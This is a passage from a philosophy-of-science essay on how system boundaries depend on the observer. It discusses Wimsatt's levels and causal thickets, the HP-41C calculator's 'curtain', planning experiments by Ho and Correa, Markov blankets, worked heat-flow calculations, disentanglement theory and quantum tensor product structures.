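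*Re-Engineering Wimsatt for Limited Beings* (2026), an introduction to Wimsatt's philosophy for working scientists, calls his position multi-perspectival realism and places it between radical scepticism and a naïve belief in the objective truth of science. On this reading, humans construct scientific knowledge, but it still connects them to reality in a trustworthy way. This is a fair description of Wimsatt's general position, but it leaves open how much of any given boundary people constructed. Only evidence about that boundary can settle this.

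### A calculator with a curtain

Wimsatt expected most interactions to stay within a level and a few to cross between levels. He called this crossing "level leakage", a term he owed to his student Stuart Glennan, and thought scientists learn about other levels partly by finding and exploiting these exceptions. A small event can have effects at a higher level only if something amplifies it. The human eye, for example, can detect a single photon, though Wimsatt put the number needed to convey information at probably about ten.

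His most detailed example is the HP-41C, a programmable calculator made by Hewlett-Packard. From 1979 to 1981 he belonged to a group of users who helped program a custom memory module for it. The calculator let users write programs in one region of memory and kept them out of the regions its system software used, behind a barrier they called the "curtain". On some early machines, a bug in the keyboard functions allowed people to create instructions that the engineers never intended. These instructions could move the curtain and change the control registers behind it, and they worked on every HP-41, including those without the bug.

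Users of "synthetic programming" gained control over individual elements of the display and single dots on the printer. Some of their programs became much faster or more powerful. They also found new ways to crash the calculator, and they had to learn the numerical codes for all the machine's instructions and how these interacted with the hardware. The group's manual was more than 500 pages long.

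The calculator illustrates on a small scale what a planner with a more detailed world model might do. For someone who knew only the official instructions, the curtain was a complete barrier. The link across it had been in every machine from the start, and the bug only helped people find it. But we can't tell from one calculator how common such links are, and Wimsatt thought leakage between levels was relatively rare. The curtain also worked only by limiting which instructions people could enter, while the walls in Simon's building physically hold back heat.

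Wimsatt pointed out that selection favours organisms that can predict their prey and are hard for their predators to predict. Organisms therefore use information wherever they can find it, including at other levels, and the resulting links make biological levels less distinct. Evolved organisms may already exploit some of the useful interactions between levels that a planner would look for.

### Perspectives and causal thickets

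Things at higher levels have more properties, and so can affect one another in more ways. As Wimsatt put it, there should be more ways to interact with a spouse than with a quark. He thought that with enough such interactions, levels no longer describe the system adequately and perspectives become necessary.

Anatomy, physiology and genetics are perspectives on an organism. Each covers several levels, and none is above or below the others, so it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features are composed of physiological processes or the other way round. Wimsatt compared perspectives to architects' cross-sections, which cut through one building at different angles and show different aspects of it. The perspectives still have common ground, because everything they describe consists of molecules and belongs to the same organism. Levels are the special case in which the parts of one perspective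 nest inside the parts of another.

A perspective also has problems that people can solve without leaving it. Wimsatt wrote that perspectives divide up problems in a nearly decomposable way, which applies Simon's idea to questions instead of things. An anatomist can describe the bones of the hand without mentioning genes, although genes strongly influenced how the hand formed. The questions can be separated even though the causes are closely connected, so the observer contributes more to the separation here than in Simon's building.

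In a later article Wimsatt suggested a way to choose between partitions. Some properties, such as mass, are aggregative, meaning that the whole is the sum of the parts however they are arranged. Scientists can draw good boundaries by looking for the partition that brings a system closest to this condition. But someone who picks the parts to make their organisation look unimportant will probably succeed. Wimsatt warned that "we are easily fooled", because approximations can exaggerate how aggregative a system is. He added that evolved systems in particular may need several complementary partitions.

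Other perspectives belong to a particular kind of creature. An animal's ecological niche contains the parts of its surroundings that affect it, and another species in the same place may have a quite different niche. In *Ecological Perspectivism*, Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira (2025) apply a similar idea to science. They argue that science offers knowledge of affordances, the interactions that reality makes possible for someone with certain instruments and abilities. Two agents with different instruments would then learn about different possibilities in the same world, and neither would be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, perspectivism has no agreed definition but is typically a position about knowledge. Wimsatt went further and listed perspectives among the things that exist.

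Perspectives also break down when too many problems need several of them at once. Wimsatt called the result a causal thicket, in which the connections are too rich for any set of levels or perspectives to capture. A thicket may seem to have a definite shape from any one side, but people looking from different sides will disagree about it. He thought that neurophysiology, psychology and the social sciences deal mostly with thickets, which are only occasionally orderly enough for a level or a perspective to work. His best guess was that such systems all come from biological or cultural evolution, which tends to produce behaviour that depends heavily on context.

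For Wimsatt, the sign of a thicket is that researchers argue constantly about methods, definitions and how to divide up the subject, while each school claims to explain more and more of it. He mentioned behaviourism, which once tried to explain all of psychology through learned responses, and rational decision theory, which treats social life as the sum of individual choices.

Arguments among researchers are weak evidence about the world, however. Wimsatt recognised that problems may cross the boundaries between perspectives because the world is tangled or because people have organised their concepts badly. He wrote that in a thicket it becomes harder to tell whether a claim is about the world or only about the concepts. He expected many of the disputes to be resolvable if the rival groups learned to talk to one another. If he was right, some of what now looks like a thicket may be an orderly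 system that people have not yet learned to describe.

Robustness ought to help decide such cases, but it works least well here. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske had introduced the idea of checking psychological traits by measuring each one with several different methods. Wimsatt reported that when they reviewed the results about thirty years later, they concluded that the approach had had only limited success in the social sciences. They blamed the complexity of the processes that affect measurement and the lack of a theory of the instruments. A questionnaire, for example, may influence the answers it collects, so when two questionnaires agree, it is hard to know whether they measured the same trait or influenced the answers in the same way.

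## How limited minds come to treat weak interactions as zero

Anyone who claims that a boundary comes partly from the observer should be able to explain how the observer produces it. Wimsatt offered an explanation of how scientists do this, which grew out of his work on the failed models of group selection. Psychologists have since studied how ordinary people decide what to leave out when they plan.

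### How research methods hide the environment

Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, described the heuristics used by reductionists, researchers who explain a system through its parts. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves time, memory or computation and usually works, but is not guaranteed to. Its errors occur in particular kinds of cases, so someone who understands how it works can often predict where it will fail. A heuristic also replaces the original problem with an easier one, and people who solve the easier problem tend to believe they have solved the original.

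Wimsatt argued that reductionist heuristics share a bias toward simplifying a system's environment more than the system itself. He reasoned that a researcher who chooses a system to study divides the world into that system and its environment. The world is too complex to study in full, so she has to simplify something. She wants to explain the system through its parts, so she keeps as much detail about them as she can and simplifies the environment first and most severely. Many researchers begin by assuming that the environment is uniform and constant, though they would not assume this about the system they want to analyse, because that would leave no parts to study.

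The bias depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. If a colleague draws it further out, he will study in detail some of what she treated as uniform background. Wimsatt therefore thought that comparing results for different boundaries might be one of the best ways to detect the bias.

He listed twenty of these heuristics, and some lead directly to the belief that a system is independent of its surroundings. One is to simplify the environment before the system when building a model. The group selection models did this by putting all migrants into a single pool, an assumption that looked like a harmless detail about the background.

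Another heuristic is to keep the environment constant during experiments. Suppose someone wants to study how heat moves inside room A of Simon's building and, to avoid disturbances, keeps room B at the same temperature as room A. The heat crossing the wall is the coupling multiplied by the temperature difference, so no heat crosses. The records will show no influence of room B on room A, whether the coupling is 6 or 600. Wimsatt's point was that researchers may take such a result as evidence of independence, although nobody has done the experiment that would establish it. Biologists who keep the environment fixed can similarly come to describe fitness as a property of a gene, when it is a relation between an organism and its environment.

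The choice of what to study can have the same effect. Gregor Mendel based his laws of heredity on seven of 22 traits, chosen because they were relatively constant and easy to score. Wimsatt inferred that Mendel had probably also excluded, without meaning to, traits that depend on epistasis, in which one gene changes the effect of another. Mendel's model ignored epistasis, so excluding these traits would have made it look more plausible. A forum post that summarises Wimsatt's 1980 paper, *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, includes a similar case from his colleague Jeffrey Schank. Laboratory rats of the Sprague-Dawley strain that have regular four-day cycles are insensitive to the pheromones of other rats. A laboratory that selects rats for regular cycles is therefore also selecting rats whose cycles are not coupled to those of their neighbours.

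Simon worried that densely connected systems escape our notice because they are too hard to understand. In the cases of Mendel and the rats, researchers could have understood the connections but missed them because they looked for regular behaviour.

Wimsatt added that these heuristics reinforce one another and hide one another's effects. For example, a simple model of the environment makes it seem reasonable to hold the environment constant in an experiment, and the results then appear to confirm the model. To counter this, he suggested that researchers check their results with several independent methods, or apply the same heuristics at more than one level of organization at once, so that the environment in one analysis is part of the system in another.

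His account explains how the appearance of independence can arise without real independence, but he did not estimate how often this happens. He considered reductionist methods powerful and did not want researchers to give them up. His account predicts that the couplings people have missed mostly connect the systems they study to the surroundings, and that these couplings show up under conditions that researchers hold constant in the laboratory. A planner looking for exploitable interactions would do well to start there.

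### Ignoring obstacles in a maze

Wimsatt relied on cases from the history of science, but experiments can test more directly how people choose what to ignore, at least in simple tasks. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people plan with a "construal", a selection of the causes and effects in a situation. For example, someone who wants to move a coffee table may think about how the table will slide but forget about the couch behind him, and so back into it when he carries out his plan.

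The model assigns each construal *c* a value:

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π<sub>*c*</sub>) − *C*(*c*)

VOR stands for "value of representation". The symbol π<sub>*c*</sub> is the best plan someone can make using only what is in *c*, and *U* measures how well this plan does in the real situation, with the couch included. *C* is the mental effort involved, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of causes and effects in *c*. The formula thus separates what the world contributes, through *U*, from what the observer contributes, through *C*.

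In the experiments, participants moved a dot through a maze to a goal. Each maze had a fixed cross of walls in the centre and several blue obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. The model subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle held in mind, so an obstacle is worth considering only if this saves more than about one step. To find the best construals, a computer tried every possible selection of obstacles, which for a maze with seven obstacles meant 128 selections.

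In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. When the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people's ratings were about 0.13 higher on average. The effect persisted when the obstacles disappeared before participants could move, which meant they had to plan the whole route in advance.

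People's reports of their own awareness may be unreliable, so the team also tested memory. They designed new mazes with some obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 participants had to pick which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

People might remember an obstacle because it was conspicuous or because they had walked past it. To test these explanations, Ho and colleagues had 88 new participants look at the same patterns for equally long without planning, and another 80 follow a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an earlier participant had chosen. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. It also predicted which obstacles people looked at when they had to uncover each one with the mouse. The team compared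 the model with ten alternative predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. On each of nine measures, removing the model's prediction worsened the statistical fit the most or second most.

This is good evidence that people leave out what does not affect their plans. It is less direct evidence about weak interactions, because every obstacle in a maze blocks the way completely, and people ignored the ones that were irrelevant to their route. The formula treats irrelevant and weak influences alike, since a weak influence usually changes the result of a plan only slightly, but the maze experiments did not test this.

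The experiments also did not show how people know what they can safely ignore. The computer had to make 128 plans to find the best simplification, which took far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. People presumably use some shortcut, which Ho and colleagues left for later research. Such a shortcut could sometimes leave out something important.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends this approach to driving. A driver who is overtaking can simplify the situation by thinking only about the car he is passing, but he may then crash into another car in the passing lane. The method uses people's actions to infer what they probably attended to, so it allows for people who simplify badly, whereas the maze studies tested whether people's simplifications are close to the best ones.

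### Splitting a journey into stages

People also simplify by dividing a task into subtasks that they can plan separately. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office, a route she rarely takes. She knows the way to the café where she stops every morning, and the route from there is easy to work out. So she plans to go to the café first, even if this is not the shortest way.

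In their model, the value of one stage of a journey is −(|π| + *t*), averaged over the plans that a search procedure may produce, where |π| is the length of the route and *t* is the number of steps the search takes to find it. The value of a journey is the sum of the values of its stages, and a good set of stopping places gives a high average value over all the journeys someone may have to make.

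Two travellers with the same map can have good reasons to divide it differently, because the best division depends on how they search. Breadth-first search, which checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on, finishes sooner if it can aim for the midpoint of the route first. So does a search that follows single paths to a gradually increasing depth. But someone who wanders at random will take longer if he has to reach a stopping place first, because he could well reach his goal without passing through it.

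Correa and colleagues compared several theories on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places, then tested people on 30 of them. Each person learned one network by making 30 longer journeys, interspersed with 30 single-step journeys. The places appeared in random positions on a circle, so distances on the screen gave no information about the network. Participants then named places they would visit on the way from one point to another. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers included the 806 who had navigated well enough.

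The version of the model that searched to gradually increasing depth predicted the answers better than two earlier theories, in which people divide a network by working out its hidden groups or by looking for compact descriptions of the best routes. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, did better still. It depends only on the map, not on the effort of thinking. Correa and colleagues suggested that people may use it, or something like it, as an easier substitute for working out which stops would save the most effort. But exact betweenness is laborious to compute, so how people find these places remains unclear.

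Bottlenecks, such as a single bridge between two parts of a town, score highly on this measure. When people break a journey at a bridge, they are responding to a real division in the world. But people also chose stopping places in the networks that had no obvious parts, usually places close to many others.

One reason for caution is that these results depend mostly on what people said. When several routes were equally short, participants' choices agreed with the stopping places they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for random choices. The link between their answers and their navigation was real but small, though the delay between the two measurements probably weakened it.

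### What cheaper computation would change

Neither team varied the weight given to mental effort, but their formulas imply what should happen if it falls. Let λ (lambda) be the weight on each unit of effort. Ho and colleagues' formula then becomes *U*(π<sub>*c*</sub>) − λ|*c*|, where |*c*| is the number of causes and effects in the construal. The original formula sets λ to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner can take account of any of three interactions, and that the savings from each simply add up:

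| Interaction | Steps saved by considering it | Worth considering if λ = 1 | Worth considering if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect on the route | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Weak effect on the route | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| No effect on the route | 0 | No | No |

The planner ignores both the weak effect and the absent one when the penalty is 1, but ignores only the absent one when the penalty is 0.1.

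The savings do not have to add up for the general pattern to hold. Let *c* be the best construal at a high price λ<sub>1</sub> and *d* the best at a lower price λ<sub>2</sub>, and write *U<sub>c</sub>* and *U<sub>d</sub>* for how well the resulting plans do. Because each construal is the best at its own price,

*U<sub>c</sub>* − λ<sub>1</sub>|*c*| ≥ *U<sub>d</sub>* − λ<sub>1</sub>|*d*| and *U<sub>d</sub>* − λ<sub>2</sub>|*d*| ≥ *U<sub>c</sub>* − λ<sub>2</sub>|*c*|.

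Adding the two inequalities gives (λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>)(|*d*| − |*c*|) ≥ 0, so *d* contains at least as many details as *c*. The second inequality then implies that *U<sub>d</sub>* is at least as high as *U<sub>c</sub>*. As thinking takes less effort, the best construal never becomes less detailed and its plan never gets worse.

For journeys, the total for a stage becomes |π| + λ*t*, where |π| is the number of steps walked and *t* is the number of steps of search. Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps to walk and 40 steps of search to find, and the route through the café takes 12 steps to walk and 15 to find. When λ is 1, the totals are 50 and 27, so the café route is better. The totals are equal when λ is 0.08, and below that the direct route is better. But if the café lies on the shortest route, stopping there saves search without adding distance, so it is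 worthwhile whenever λ is above zero.

So both models imply that a planner able to compute easily would drop the divisions people accept even though they make the result worse, and keep those that do not make it worse.

Even if computation took less effort, people would still miss some couplings. In the model of Ho and colleagues, people choose from a fixed list of possible causes and effects. If a coupling is not on the list, people cannot include it in their plan by thinking harder. Someone must first discover it by measurement or experiment. The environmental influences that the researchers Wimsatt describes control away never reach the list.

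The computation needed can also grow faster than the price of computing falls. Each additional detail doubles the number of construals, so doubling the speed of a planner that checks them all lets it handle only one more detail. Seventy details would give about 10<sup>21</sup> construals. Even a very fast planner would therefore need shortcuts to decide what to ignore, and those shortcuts would miss some details that matter.

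### Who decides where a mechanism ends

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon, as the muscles and valves of the heart pump blood. In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver argued that where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type, unavoidably depend partly on convention. William Bechtel went further in 2015, arguing that mechanisms have no clear edges in biological networks where a few highly connected elements link almost everything. He held that scientists posit bounded mechanisms as idealisations, which can be very useful even if nothing in the world corresponds to them exactly.

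Wimsatt had described how investigators in practice have to choose how finely to describe a system's parts and where to draw its outer boundary. Someone who explains how a bacterium controls a group of genes has to mention the molecule that represses them, but can leave out the quantum mechanics of its bonds. The boundary has to include every relevant part, and Wimsatt noted that successful reductionists often have to move it outwards. Biologists have found, for instance, that the whole cell is the right unit for understanding how genes replicate.

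These examples suggest that investigators choose the question, and that the world then largely determines which parts matter for it. A biologist can choose whether to study replication, but if she does, she cannot leave out most of the cell. Bechtel's networks are harder for a realist to explain. If influence fades gradually across a network, even a precise question does not fix the boundary, and the investigator has to decide how small an influence to ignore.

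Casti (1985), in *On System Complexity*, argued that complexity belongs less to a system than to the interaction between the system and whoever observes or controls it. An observer finds a system simple if they have only a few different ways to interact with it. Casti could use his ballpoint pen only to write, but a chemical engineer could also analyse the plastic, the ink and the design of the tip, so the pen was far more complex to the engineer.

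On Casti's account, the world becomes more complex to a more capable observer, because every new skill or instrument adds ways to interact with it. A planner with finer measurements than ours would therefore see more interactions in ordinary objects. But an engineer's skills only determine which properties of a pen's plastic and ink she can use. The pen has those properties whether or not she can use them.

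Casti did not apply his own view consistently. He wrote that the three-body problem, which asks how three objects move under one another's gravity, is "intrinsically" more complex than any sequence of two-body problems, a difference that does not depend on who is trying to solve them.

His example of an easily decomposed system is more troubling. He wrote that moving Native Americans to reservations had no major effect on the dominant social structure in Arizona, because the two groups were only weakly coupled and could therefore be studied separately. He judged the coupling by its effect on the settlers, but the settlers' effect on the people who had to move was enormous. Coupling can be negligible in one direction and very strong in the other, so an observer who measures only one side may report a boundary that people on the other side would not recognise.

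### Markov blankets

The statistical version of this dispute concerns Markov blankets, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables that influence one another. A Markov blanket of a variable, or of a group of variables, is a set of other variables such that, once we know their values, the rest of the network gives us no further information about that variable or group.

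Simon's building can illustrate the idea when the aim is to predict how temperatures will change over the next moment. Room A exchanges heat with cubicles B1 and B2 but not with room C. Someone who knows the temperatures of room A and both cubicles can't improve the prediction for room A by also measuring room C, so B1 and B2 form a blanket around room A.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to mark the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane. This is part of his free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping what they sense close to what they expect. In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this work confuses a "Pearl blanket", which is a tool for reasoning about a model, with a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment.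 They argued that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not by itself establish such a physical boundary.

The building supports their objection in two ways. Even an arbitrary group of cubicles has a blanket. Cubicles A1 and C3 are in different rooms and share no wall, but A2, B1, B2 and C2 form a blanket around them. So having a blanket does not show that a group is a real unit. The blanket also changes if the modeller rounds small couplings to zero. If he ignores every coupling of 2 or less, room A exchanges heat with nothing in his model and no longer needs a blanket.

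A realist can reply that these blankets still reflect the building. If the couplings in the model are accurate, it is a fact about the walls that B1 and B2 separate room A from room C. To identify the rooms as the natural parts, though, we also need to know how strong the couplings are.

### When a simplification keeps working

A general reply to those who place boundaries in the observer is that if people have treated an interaction as zero for centuries and their plans have nearly always worked, the simplest explanation is that the interaction really is close to zero. Ho and colleagues' formula expresses part of this reply, because a construal has a high value only if the plan based on it succeeds in the real maze, which still contains the obstacles the construal ignores.

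In the early twentieth century, geneticists who worked on fruit flies could explain in detail how traits pass from parents to offspring, but not how genes produce those traits during development. Their critics thought a theory of heredity had to explain both. According to Wimsatt, Hermann Muller settled the matter in 1922 by pointing out that mutations with radically different effects on an organism were equally heritable. So how a gene is passed on must be separate from how it affects the body. The geneticists had been able to ignore development because inheritance really was independent of it in this respect.

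But the separation worked only for explaining how traits are passed on. Biologists combined genetics with the theory of evolution without giving development a significant role. Wimsatt thought that this "unnatural rift" began to close only towards the end of the century, when some biologists started to study evolution and development together. The success of a simplification is evidence mainly about the part of the world in which people have used it.

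The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the simplification could have failed. Suppose an ignored coupling, if it mattered, would spoil one prediction in five. If ten independent predictions all succeed, the coupling probably doesn't matter, because otherwise the chance of ten successes would be only about 11%. But if researchers hold constant the condition that would reveal the coupling, their predictions will succeed whether or not it matters, so the successes are not evidence that the coupling can be ignored, however many there are.

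Everyday success falls between these cases. People's experience is a better test than a single controlled experiment because it covers varied conditions, but they seldom look for the conditions under which their simplifications fail. Users of the HP-41C, for example, could have run official programs for years without discovering that anything could cross the curtain.

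## How a boundary depends on tolerance, time and choice of variables

A simplification can also keep working because nobody measures closely enough, or waits long enough, to see it fail. We can calculate the precision and time needed to see the failure in a building smaller than Simon's. It has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and its outside walls let no heat through. A thin partition separates cubicle A1 from A2, and another separates B1 from B2. The wall between the rooms separates A1 from B1 and A2 from B2.

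The exchange rate across a partition is 1 per hour, so when two neighbouring cubicles differ by one degree, the cooler one warms at 1 degree per hour and the warmer one cools equally fast. The rate across the wall, ε, is 0.01 per hour. The coupling between the rooms is therefore a hundredth of the coupling inside them, which makes the building nearly decomposable.

Suppose that room B starts 10 degrees warmer than room A. The difference between the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.02 per hour, because A warms while B cools, so after *t* hours it is 10e<sup>−0.02*t*</sup> degrees. Room A gains half of what the difference loses, and its average rises by

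5(1 − e<sup>−0.02*t*</sup>) degrees.

The rise is about 0.1 degrees after one hour and 1.9 after 24 hours. It approaches 5 degrees as the rooms reach the same temperature.

### How long the rooms count as separate

An observer who treats the rooms as separate will predict that room A stays at its starting temperature. This prediction is good enough until the rise exceeds the observer's tolerance. Solving the formula for *t* gives the time this takes:

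| Tolerance (degrees) | How long the rooms count as separate |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | Always |
| 1 | 11.2 hours |
| 0.5 | 5.3 hours |
| 0.1 | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 6 minutes |

The coupling is the same in every row, and only the observer's tolerance changes. When the tolerance is small, making it ten times finer cuts the time the rooms count as separate to about a tenth. An observer with a tolerance of 0.01 degrees would find them separate for 5.3 hours only if the wall let through about a fiftieth as much heat. So if someone reports that two rooms were independent for five hours, we can't tell whether the wall insulated well or the thermometer was imprecise.

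The starting temperatures matter too. If room B starts only 1 degree warmer, room A never warms by more than half a degree, and an observer with a tolerance of 0.5 degrees would never notice the coupling.

Tolerance covers both differences observers can't detect and differences they don't care about. A better thermometer reduces only the first kind, and so does more computation, up to a point. If each reading has a random error of about 0.5 degrees, the average of 2,500 independent readings has an error of about 0.01 degrees. An observer with enough time and memory to average many readings can therefore find a coupling that one reading would miss, as long as the thermometer isn't consistently wrong in one direction.

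### Detecting heat and using it

An observer can detect a coupling without being able to use it. Simon made a related distinction between descriptions of "the world as sensed", such as a blueprint that helps people recognise an object, and of "the world as acted upon", such as a recipe for making it. He thought organisms survive by connecting the two kinds of description to find the actions that lead to the state they want.

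Suppose both rooms start at the same temperature and a planner wants to warm room A by 1 degree, but can heat only room B. If the planner holds B at *D* degrees above the starting temperature, A warms by *D*(1 − e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>) degrees in *t* hours. The rate is now 0.01, because B no longer cools. To warm A by 1 degree, the planner therefore needs *D* = 1/(1 − e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>).

| Time available | How much warmer B must be | Heat needed, compared with heating A directly |
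|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 degrees | About 100 times as much |
| 24 hours | 4.7 degrees | 5.7 times as much |
| 100 hours | 1.6 degrees | 2.6 times as much |

The last column assumes that all cubicles are alike. It includes both the heat that warms B and the heat that reaches A, so the figure cannot fall below two.

This formula does not depend on the planner's thermometer. A more precise one lets the planner detect the coupling sooner but does not make the coupling easier to use. More time does, whereas meeting a goal within an hour would require making room B too hot to work in.

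The answer changes if the planner wants to send information instead of heat. Suppose someone in room B wants to signal to someone in room A within an hour and can do so only by heating B. If the receiver can't detect less than 0.5 degrees, B must be about 50 degrees warmer. If the receiver has a finer thermometer that can detect 0.01 degrees, 1 degree warmer is enough. Someone in A who only wants to know whether B is heated doesn't need to act, much as the safe-cracker in Simon's example needs only to hear the clicks.

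A weak coupling can also take little energy to use if something on the other side amplifies its effect. If a sensor in room A turns on A's heater after a rise of 0.01 degrees, warming room B by 1 degree for an hour will trigger it, and the heater then supplies the heat that warms A. A planner looking for exploitable interactions should therefore look for weak couplings that carry information or lead to an amplifier. Better measurement alone helps little when the effect has to be large and its energy has to come through the coupling.

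### Averages and differences

So far the description has used the temperatures of the four cubicles. A planner could describe the same building with four other numbers, each a combination of those temperatures:

| Quantity | Formula | Decay rate per hour | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole building | (A1 + A2 + B1 + B2)/4 | 0 | Never |
| Difference between the rooms | (B1 + B2 − A1 − A2)/2 | 0.02 | 35 hours |
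| Difference between cubicles 1 and 2, the rooms taken together | (A1 − A2 + B1 − B2)/2 | 2 | 21 minutes |
| Difference between cubicles 1 and 2 in A, compared with B | (A1 − A2 − B1 + B2)/2 | 2.02 | 21 minutes |

Each of the four averages and differences changes at its own rate, whatever the values of the other three, so the couplings between them are exactly zero. The building is therefore completely decomposable in these variables, but only nearly decomposable when we describe it by cubicles. Whether the coupling is weak depends on the variables we choose, even though the walls stay the same.

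We can form two pairs of variables from the four temperatures that pass Simon's test better than the rooms do. One pair is the sums of the temperatures in facing cubicles, A1 + B1 and A2 + B2, and the other is the differences, A1 − B1 and A2 − B2. The two sums are coupled to each other at a rate of 1 per hour, as are the two differences. The sums are not coupled to the differences at all, whereas the rooms have a coupling of 0.01 between them.

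The same is true of larger buildings. If all the cubicles are alike and heat flows equally easily in both directions, the matrix of exchange rates is symmetric, and a standard theorem of algebra guarantees that a symmetric matrix can be split in this way. Even a building where every cubicle exchanged heat with every other at the same rate would split into independent quantities. Simon's claim that few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable is true if we fix the variables beforehand, as he did with cubicles and atomic nuclei. But if we allow any combination of those variables, every symmetric linear system qualifies, so the property no longer distinguishes among them. Nonlinear systems generally do not split so neatly.

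The decay rates, however, do not depend on the choice of variables. Any four independent combinations of the temperatures give the same rates of 0, 0.02, 2 and 2.02, with a hundredfold gap between the two slow rates and the two fast ones. Because of this gap, two numbers are enough to describe the building after a few hours. In this building the two room averages also have closure, meaning that their current values predict their future values as well as all four temperatures would.

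But we can't work out where the walls are from the rates alone. Four separate objects, each losing heat to its surroundings at one of these rates, would produce the same list without sharing a wall.

### Are local variables privileged?

A realist can reply that averages and differences are mathematical conveniences, and that the cubicles are the real parts because people can measure and heat them one at a time.

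The calculation supports this reply for anyone who intends to act. If a heater quickly warms A1 by 4 degrees, the building's average rises by 1 degree, and the difference between the rooms and the other two differences each change by 2. The four quantities are independent only while nobody disturbs the building, because a disturbance in one place changes all of them. In the description by cubicles, nearly all of the heat stays in room A for the first few hours. Draughts, heaters and people tend to act in one place, so the division into rooms is a better guide to what they will affect.

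Which variables a planner can measure and change one at a time depends on its instruments. A thermocouple, a pair of joined wires of different metals, responds directly to the difference in temperature between two places. A heat pump that cools room A and warms room B changes the difference between the rooms and leaves the average almost unchanged, apart from the heat of its motor. Someone who had only such a pump and a boiler that warmed all four cubicles equally could change the average and the difference independently, but could not warm a single cubicle.

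Defining "local" by distance does not remove the difficulty. Simon noted that we usually identify the parts of physical and biological systems by their position in space, as we pick out raisins in a cake. For social systems, he proposed asking who interacts with whom instead of who lives near whom. The two methods usually agree, since things that interact strongly tend to be close together, but nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions at great distances. As more interactions run through such channels, distance becomes a less reliable way to find the parts.

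The reply therefore explains why people with similar bodies and tools would agree about the rooms and be right to use that division. But it does not show that every planner would have to use it, because the argument depends on which actions are possible and easy, and those can differ between planners.

### What observations alone cannot fix

An observer who can't act on a system has less evidence about its structure. Machine learning researchers met this difficulty when they tried to train programs to find the independent causes behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour, without labelling those causes. They call a representation disentangled if a change in one real cause changes only one number in it.

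Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that observations alone can't guarantee recovery of the hidden factors that produced them. For any set of two or more statistically independent hidden factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which each new factor depends, nearly everywhere, on every original one.

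A simple case resembles the sums and differences across the wall. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be independent and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Then (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution. Any images generated from the first pair could equally have come from the second, through a process that converts the second pair into the first before producing the image. The images would have identical statistics, so a program could not determine which pair was real, however much data it had. If each variable in its representation perfectly matched one variable in one pair, each would combine both variables in the other pair.

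The team then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starting points on each of seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors, which a program facing an unfamiliar system would not know. Models with better separated factors also did not appear to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

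The theorem is strong evidence against the idea that the parts can be found from data alone, but it covers arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues pointed out that real data may have structure that a program with suitable built-in assumptions could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. But the assumptions have to match the data, and observations of this kind can't confirm that they do.

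The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only separate samples. Someone who watches the building over time learns its decay rates, and someone who can heat one cubicle and observe the effects learns still more. The result is therefore a much weaker objection to a planner that can experiment than to one that has only records.

### Subsystems and operations in quantum physics

Physicists have most closely examined how boundaries depend on the choice of variables in quantum mechanics, where the question can be stated exactly. The possible states of a quantum system make up a mathematical space called a Hilbert space. To divide the system into parts, physicists write this space as a product of smaller spaces, one for each part. They call such a division a tensor product structure, and the same space allows infinitely many.

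The choice of how to divide a system has physical consequences because it determines which states are entangled. A state is entangled if we can't describe it completely by giving each part a state of its own. Liu and Sun showed in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure* that, unless the number of dimensions is prime, any given state is unentangled under some "man-made" division, even if it is entangled under the "God-given" one.

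Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004), in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, argued that the available interactions and measurements determine how a system divides into parts. Their example has two qubits, each of which reads 0 or 1 when measured. Four states of the pair, called Bell states, are as strongly entangled as two qubits can be. In two of these states the readings always agree, and in the other two they always differ. Within each group, one state has a plus sign and the other a minus sign.

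We can therefore identify a Bell state by two properties, agreement and sign, and treat these as the parts instead of the qubits. Each Bell state has a definite value of both, so it is not entangled with respect to these parts. Exchanging the two qubits can never entangle them with each other, but it can entangle agreement with sign.

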